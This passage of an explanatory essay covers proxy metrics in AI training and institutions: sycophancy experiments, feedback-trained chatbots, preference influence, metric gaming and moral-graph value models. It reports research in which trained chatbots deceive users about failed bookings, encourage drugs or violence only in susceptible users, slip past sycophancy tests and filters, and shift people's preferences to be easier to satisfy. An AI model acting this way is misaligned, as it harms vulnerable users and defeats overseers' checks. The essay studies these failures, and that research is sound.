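The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The differences could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them contrite, or both. The critical chatbot's instructions also called the user's conduct "morally unacceptable", harsher than a tactful friend would be, so participants might have liked a gentler critic nearly as much as the flatterer. The study measured people's intentions immediately afterwards. The real conflicts were ambiguous, and some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The effect on judgement is still large enough to matter, and it appeared when people discussed their own lives.

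### Why approval is a poor safeguard

Ratings catch many of a chatbot's failures, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They work best when the user can see the fault, such as missing quantities in a recipe. But users may not mark down a chatbot that harms them. In the experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would favour the same replies, just as a perfect cost model favoured the patient with better access to care.

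Tracking return visits doesn't solve this either. A company can learn from a fall in return visits that its social media feed is hooking people, but participants who spoke to the flattering chatbot were more willing to come back. They thought they had received good advice and didn't feel they had wasted an evening.

### Different treatment for a susceptible minority

Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings. They cost nothing to collect, satisfied users tend to use the product more, and the ratings can help adapt a chatbot to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what stronger training of this kind might do. In its experiments, small language models were trained on feedback from users simulated by other language models. These simulated users wanted emotional support, help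 with a booking, advice about a risky choice or answers to political questions.

The models had already gone through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, harmful replies became common in all four settings. In the therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views.

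In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in some way. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible, while the rest rated sound advice more highly. The trained chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with everybody else. It told them apart using clues in the information it had about each user, which in the main version included signs that the person was gullible or dependent. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on those signs.

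With invented numbers, suppose that 90 of every 98 ordinary users approve of sound advice and that both susceptible users approve only of encouragement.

| How the chatbot behaves | Approvals per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 90 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 92 |

Training for approval favours the last row, even though nobody instructed the chatbot to treat any user differently. The average rating barely changes, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

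Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change too. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as before training. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and began to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, it usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user, but they caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

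All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers say that some were unrealistic, especially those who asked about risky choices. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce when some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do so or whether any commercial chatbot has developed such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are a somewhat safer source of ratings, because a model usually has no information about the annotator and can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

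### Preferences that a chatbot can change

A chatbot that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants, as well as appealing to preferences they already have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about health. She would end up content with her diet, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

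To analyse such cases, they let the value of an outcome depend on the person's state of mind. Let $\theta_t$ be that state at step $t$, and let $R_{\theta}$ be the value that a person in state $\theta$ gives to what happens. A designer could add up satisfaction as the person feels it at each step, or judge everything by the person's original preferences:

$$U_{\text{real time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}.$$

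In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. The original Bob values each showing at −100, while Bob as a believer values it at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, ten steps give these totals:

| Whose preferences count | Always show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | 0 |
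| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

Under the first standard, the system accepts a loss of 100 at the first step and then gains 100 at each of the other nine. The plan breaks even over two steps and yields a net gain over any longer period. This complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Counting satisfaction over a longer period can penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it can also reward a system for changing people until they are easier to satisfy. Counting it over a very short period can encourage other kinds of influence.

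Judging by Bob's original preferences protects him here, but the same standard can stop people from growing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. Suppose he values having them challenged at −100 now and would value it at +100 once he had changed. The totals are the same as Bob's. A chatbot that follows Charlie's original preferences would never challenge him, even if he would have come to question those patterns himself.

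Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to challenge Charlie, at least gently. A designer can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone, so they have to judge which changes are legitimate. A test on a fixed set of recorded preferences would also miss the influence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticise such tests of recommendation algorithms for leaving out what the algorithm does to its users once it is running.

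Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding whose preferences count, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each standard either leads to influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. They conclude that there may be no general solution but are cautiously optimistic about building acceptable assistants, because people manage without one when they help friends whose wishes change.

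## Proposals for better metrics and fuller models of what people value

The modest proposals accept that institutions will go on using metrics, and try to make them harder to game and less likely to mislead. A library service, for example, can improve its loan-count metric without deciding which version of a user a machine should obey. The ambitious proposals start from the suspicion that a number, or even a full ranking of someone's preferences, is the wrong way to record what a person values.

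### Several measures at once

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics together because they are harder to game than one. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced a bonus based on billable hours with seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds that a single measure can leave out things that matter. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, teaching art or science does not count towards it. Adding even a crude count of hours spent on art gives the school some reason to keep teaching it. In the eye clinic model, rewarding follow-ups as well as new appointments had the same effect.

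A slate also reduces noise, but only if the measures make different errors. Suppose that each of $k$ measures equals the goal plus an error, that $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal, and that a share $c$ of the error is common to all the measures. The average of the measures then has a correlation with the goal of

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)}}.$$

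Averaging several measures helps less when they share errors. If each measure has a correlation of 0.6 with the goal, the average of four has a correlation of 0.83 when their errors are unrelated. If half of the error is common to all of them, the average of four reaches only 0.69, and adding more measures cannot raise it above 0.73. Tests in five subjects share an error if teachers alter the answers in all five, and Manheim notes that the extra tests also use up class time.

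Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing a set of measures to one score, but a firm that pays each lawyer one bonus has to combine them somehow, and the weights it chooses then matter as much as Facebook's did.

Qualitative accounts can also reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know beforehand which metrics would capture users' experiences, because nobody can foresee everything they will experience. The testers who told OpenAI that its flattering model felt slightly off had noticed something the company's metrics missed. Human judgement has its own faults, though. Manheim suggests that programmers who rate each other's work will mark down code that is written fast but sloppily, and warns that they may also flatter their raters or undermine their rivals.

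### Hidden, random and limited metrics

An exam is an example of a secret metric. Pupils know the subject but not the questions, so their best plan is to learn the subject. Manheim points out that this works only while people understand the goal, and that the metric becomes less secret as they see what earns a reward, so schools have to write new questions every year. Evaluators can also choose the measures after people have done the work. To prevent favouritism, he suggests that evaluators announce a list of measures beforehand and then only drop items or change their weights.

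Randomly choosing which task to reward can work well when both tasks are measurable. In the eye clinic model, a reward of 6 for each unit of effort on new appointments led staff to abandon follow-ups, and the net value fell to 36. Suppose the clinic instead tosses a coin at the end of the month and pays the 6 for whichever task comes up. Staff who don't mind risk will treat this as a reward of 3 on each task, put 6 units of effort into both, and produce a net value of 54. The clinic also needs to measure only one task each month. Real staff may want extra pay for the gamble, though, and Manheim expects people to see random rewards as unfair.

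These methods make gaming harder, but they don't help when the proxy was wrong from the start, as predicted cost was for health need.

For failures at the extremes, the remedy is to push less hard. An institution can set a standard and stop there, or it can use a *quantilizer*, a proposal from AI research that Thomas and Uminsky mention. A quantilizer ranks the options that people would ordinarily consider by the metric, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so for any kind of harm,

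$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[\text{harm}].$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans that branch managers submit is a disguised disaster, such as lending picture books by the crate. A library service that picks at random from the top 10% by forecast loans has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing a disaster, while one that always takes the top plan might choose a disaster every time. Picking at random gives up some loans, and the guarantee doesn't help if the ordinary plans are bad.

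Standards can backfire as well. Manheim describes how airlines began to treat the legal limit on crews' working hours as a target. He thinks some crews may now be more overworked than they were before anyone counted their hours.

### Testing before use

Manheim also recommends *pre-gaming*, in which designers imagine, before introducing a metric, how people would exploit it. This catches the tricks that the designers can think of. However, they may add too many rules to prevent these tricks. If a school counts classroom hours and then adds separate rules for lesson planning, consulting colleagues and so on, teachers lose the freedom to decide which of these would help their pupils most. Because conditions change, Manheim also wants institutions to set a date for reviewing each metric.

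Manheim supports his advice with examples but reports no trial comparing institutions that do and don't follow it. The best evidence for testing comes from the Nairobi experiment, which produced a more robust rule, and Amsterdam's pilot, which exposed a faulty correction. Neither kind of test can show whether the goal itself makes sense. Manheim says that when the people in charge want incompatible things, they need to negotiate a compromise first, and that sometimes they should abandon the metric.

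A measure can still be useful without rewards attached. Managers could use performance figures to find mentors for struggling staff rather than to award bonuses. But such restraint may not last. Britain's phonics check was introduced to find children at risk of reading problems but came to be used to grade teachers and schools.

### Value capture

All this advice assumes that the people who use a metric remember what it stands for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in his paper *Value Capture* (2024) and his book *The Score* (2026) that they often stop remembering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

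1. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. The person enters a setting that offers a simple version of those values, usually a number.
3. The simple version, unaltered, comes to dominate the person's decisions.
4. Institutions design such numbers to mean the same thing everywhere, so the numbers leave out whatever is particular to one person or place.
5. The person has therefore let an outsider decide what matters, and no longer adjusts it in the light of experience.

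The branch manager who borrowed 400 books on her own card was gaming the metric, because she knew that nobody would read them. A manager subject to value capture would sincerely believe that a branch with more loans is a better library. Nguyen doesn't object to scores as such. Board game players also chase a narrow score, but they only pursue it until the game ends.

One of Nguyen's own examples is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. It fits the first two premises well. Law schools had different missions, applicants had to think about what they wanted from one, and the ranking offered a single list instead. It also fits the fourth, since a national list can't take account of an applicant who wants to defend tenants in her home town.

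The third premise is harder to establish. An applicant who prefers the school ranked 12th to the one ranked 20th may have adopted the ranking as her own idea of a good education, or she may be responding sensibly to the fact that employers look at it. To tell the two apart, one would have to know whether she would still want the higher-ranked school if no employer could see its rank. Companies raise the same difficulty. Facebook's refusal to accept a fall in MSI looks like value capture, but activity on the site also made money, so self-interest could explain it.

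Business researchers call a similar mistake *surrogation*, which Manheim describes as managers forgetting that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for a strategy and treating the two as identical. In an experiment he cites, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that people paid on several measures of a strategy made this mistake less than people paid on one. That supports the advice to use a slate of metrics, though an experiment on pay can't show that anyone's deeper values changed.

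The main reply to Nguyen is that simple shared measures let strangers cooperate. An applicant who has never met a lawyer can consult a law school ranking when she has no relatives in the profession to ask which school would suit her, and an employer a thousand miles away will understand what the ranking means. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need numbers like this, but objects to people letting the numbers determine what they themselves care about. The distinction is reasonable but hard to act on, because an applicant who ignores the ranking while every employer uses it may get the education that suits her and then be unable to find a job.

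### From connection to revenue

If one person can't easily opt out of a metric, the institutions that use it have to change. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe someone who wants meaningful connection with other people. A social media feed records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. An AI system that does exactly what the company wants will still serve people badly if the company is pursuing the wrong metric. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, which they call full-stack alignment.

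A little arithmetic shows how quickly a value can fade along such a chain. Suppose each number depends on the one before it plus unrelated noise, with a correlation of 0.8 at every link. Connection and revenue are three links apart, so their correlation is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51.$$

The figures are invented, and real investors also read the news. But every link in the chain can look sound to the people on either side of it even when the two ends of the chain are only weakly related.

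Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on economists and AI developers representing what people want as an ordering, in which A is preferred to B and B to C. An ordering mixes values with everything else that affects a choice. If someone puts a career before relationships, the ordering is the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for such influences, for instance by excluding choices affected by addiction. But to do this they need a standard for what counts as a sound choice, and they can't get that standard from the ordering itself.

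A preference ordering also leaves out people's reasons. Two library members might both prefer late opening to a new café, one because she works shifts and the other because he likes the quiet. If the library then considers home delivery, their reasons suggest it would suit her better than him, but nobody could work that out from the ordering. Edelman and colleagues add that such a model would represent the rejection of slavery as a mere change of taste.

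A defender of preferences can answer that a detailed enough ordering would capture all of this by ranking every combination of circumstances. Edelman and colleagues reply that there are too many combinations for this to be practical. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million combinations.

Written principles can include reasons, and AI companies use them to guide chatbots. But suppose the principle is "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues argue that the principle doesn't determine which to choose, and that each sentence added to fix a problem may conflict with the others. Public consultations on such principles also attract slogans and vague wishes, such as "The AI should be fun". This part of their case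 relies on examples, without measuring how often a chatbot interprets the same principle inconsistently.

Their alternative is a *thick model of value*. Philosophers call a concept like generosity thick because it describes conduct as well as praising it. A thick model has to do three things:

- It must separate values from cravings, fads and outside pressure, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for connection.
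- It must represent what people value together, such as trust within a community.
- It must include enough of the reasoning behind a value to apply it in a new situation.

To meet these demands, a designer must decide what can count as a value. One option is to accept only things that people consider part of living well, not things they want merely as a means, such as wealth. Another is to accept a new value only if it corrects an error in an old one or reconciles two that conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might settle on respect for the other person, which explains when each should come first. Edelman and colleagues compare such rules to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

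### The moral graph

The most developed example is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), by three of the same researchers. It defines a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, provided that it matters for its own sake. When someone looks for a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend, checking that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk expresses a value, but checking that it is open does not.

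They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 how the chatbot should respond. When people offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own. It then summarised the answers on a "values card". About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with statements like "Abortion is murder".

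GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most participants thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, which applied only in that context. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The typical participant took 15 minutes.

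To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. In a simple version, each value has the score

$$r_v = 1 + 0.85\sum_{u \to v}\frac{r_u}{n_u},$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than each of three others, and value D wiser than A. The three others score 1, A scores $1 + 0.85 \times 3 = 3.55$, and D scores $1 + 0.85 \times 3.55 = 4.02$. D wins with one arrow against A's three, because it inherits much of A's support. This lets a little-known but wise value rise. It also means that a group could gain a lot by swaying the one comparison at the top.

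Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. In a follow-up survey, the method scored higher on every question about legitimacy than a rival one in which people vote on each other's written statements. *Full-Stack Alignment* presents another figure, 89%, as agreement that both the process and the result were fair, but participants were asked whether their own value had ended up in a fair position relative to two neighbouring values.

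The researchers also examined whether the graph would give weight to relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants said that they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

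In a further test, participants endorsed values from other people's scenarios (38.3%) about as often as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But many cards may be general enough to fit almost any situation, which would weaken the claim that they give precise guidance.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story may have swayed people. A stronger test would show half the participants a story in which the change between the same two values runs in the opposite direction.

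### A food charity's allocation rule

No one has yet used the moral graph to make a real decision, but participants in an earlier project designed a rule for a working charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers collect donated food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries, and someone has to choose the recipient each time. Choosing the nearest one means a shorter drive for the volunteer, but another may need the food more.

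In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Each participant built a model of how they thought the charity should choose recipients. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by a *Borda count*, in which first place among $m$ recipients earns $m-1$ points, second place $m-2$, and last place none. Staff see the recommendations with an explanation and make the final decision.

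Take an invented vote among a nearby pantry, a large shelter and a rural pantry:

| | Nearby pantry | Large shelter | Rural pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models rank nearby, shelter, rural | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two models rank shelter, rural, nearby | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The shelter wins because everybody ranks it first or second, even though a majority prefers the nearby pantry. The count can be manipulated. If the three had put the shelter last, the totals would have been 6, 4 and 5, and the nearby pantry would have won. Since the votes come from the models, a participant would have to plan this in advance and answer many questions insincerely.

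*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that a few dozen people took part in the project's early stages, and many compared as many as 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted such choices among hundreds of possible recipients with roughly 90% accuracy.

Lee and colleagues report that participants were confident the models represented their beliefs, and that they trusted the combined rule and considered it fair. Participants also became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. When the researchers ran the rule on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. This test doesn't show how donors or volunteers would respond to the rule over time. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people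 built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

WeBuildAI relies on the preference orderings that Edelman and colleagues criticise, and it seems to have worked. The participants knew the subject, the options changed little from day to day, and nobody was trying to keep them hooked. Orderings are a much poorer record of what people value when those conditions fail, as they often do in a social media feed.

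### Who decides which wishes count

Someone has to write a thick model's rule for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues say they restrict only the form of values and leave the content to the people concerned, but form and content are hard to separate. Someone who says that abortion is murder may be making a claim about what is right, and an interview about what they pay attention to when they choose may turn that claim into something milder, such as helping a pregnant girl find a wise mentor. The graph then no longer shows the disagreement, even though nobody has resolved it.

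The researchers have some evidence on their side. Participants who began with more ideological statements felt as well represented by their values as the others did. This is reassuring about sincere people in a 15-minute exercise, but it doesn't show what an organised campaign could do. Klingefjord and colleagues leave malicious participants to later work.

A different rule would include different desires. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a desire is more truly a person's own if the person wants to have it. A smoker's craving for cigarettes fails this test if she wishes she didn't have it, and so does a lawyer's desire to practice law if she chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. A man's desire to be rich passes if he has thought about it and holds it wholeheartedly, though a model that treats wealth only as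 a means would leave it out. Brown's rule also supports giving users control over their feeds.

A system that discounts what people click on in favour of what they would endorse on reflection is open to the charge of paternalism, because it overrules them, at least for the moment. One reply is that existing systems already favour some wishes, usually the impulsive ones, and that people could inspect and dispute a written list of their values. The reply is fair, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Edelman and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI system is helping someone think or subtly manipulating them.

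### Time and fatigue

The moral graph took 500 people about 15 minutes each, or roughly 125 hours in total, to cover three requests to a chatbot. That is a small effort for a company that serves millions of users, but a small charity may struggle to get 100 comparisons from each of its volunteers. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of consultations that change nothing, and Amsterdam carried on after its welfare recipients had asked it to stop. Such methods are also hard to scale up to whole countries, and the moral graph's results come only from Americans.

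People can also take part in a system without having power over it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems built from components that many people contribute, and suggests that those components could vote as the models in WeBuildAI did. The researchers acknowledge that they ran their own systems centrally.

### One more proxy

One of the values cards, "Epistemic Humility", directs attention to doubts about a claim and to the difference between fact and speculation. Training a chatbot on this card would require people or another model to rate how well each reply follows it. That rating is a metric, and the chatbot could raise it by expressing doubt about statements that are certainly true.

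Klingefjord and colleagues reply that each value in the graph applies only in a particular context, so no single value governs everything the chatbot does. They also argue that these values are closer to what people really care about than preferences are, so optimising them should do less damage. They haven't tested either claim, and they admit that training could still over-optimise a value within its context.

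The formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n selection suggests how much a better proxy might help. In the earlier example, the true score peaked at 1, at a distance of 2 from the starting model. If a richer model of value halved $\beta$, the term for the proxy's errors, the score would peak at 2, at a distance of 4. It would still fall after that, reaching zero at a distance of 8. If moral graphs behave like the reward models in that study, developers could optimise further and gain more before they had to stop.

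Tying payment to a better metric could also increase the pressure to game it. Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that would pay companies, on behalf of thousands of customers, according to how much each company helps those customers flourish. Each company would then have a financial reason to raise the measure of flourishing by any means available, including teaching customers to give answers that score well. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to such manipulation among the problems still to solve.

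When Klingefjord and colleagues published their results, they were training a chatbot on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it. Even if users did, that wouldn't settle the objection, because the people who discussed their quarrels with a flattering chatbot also preferred the flattering one.
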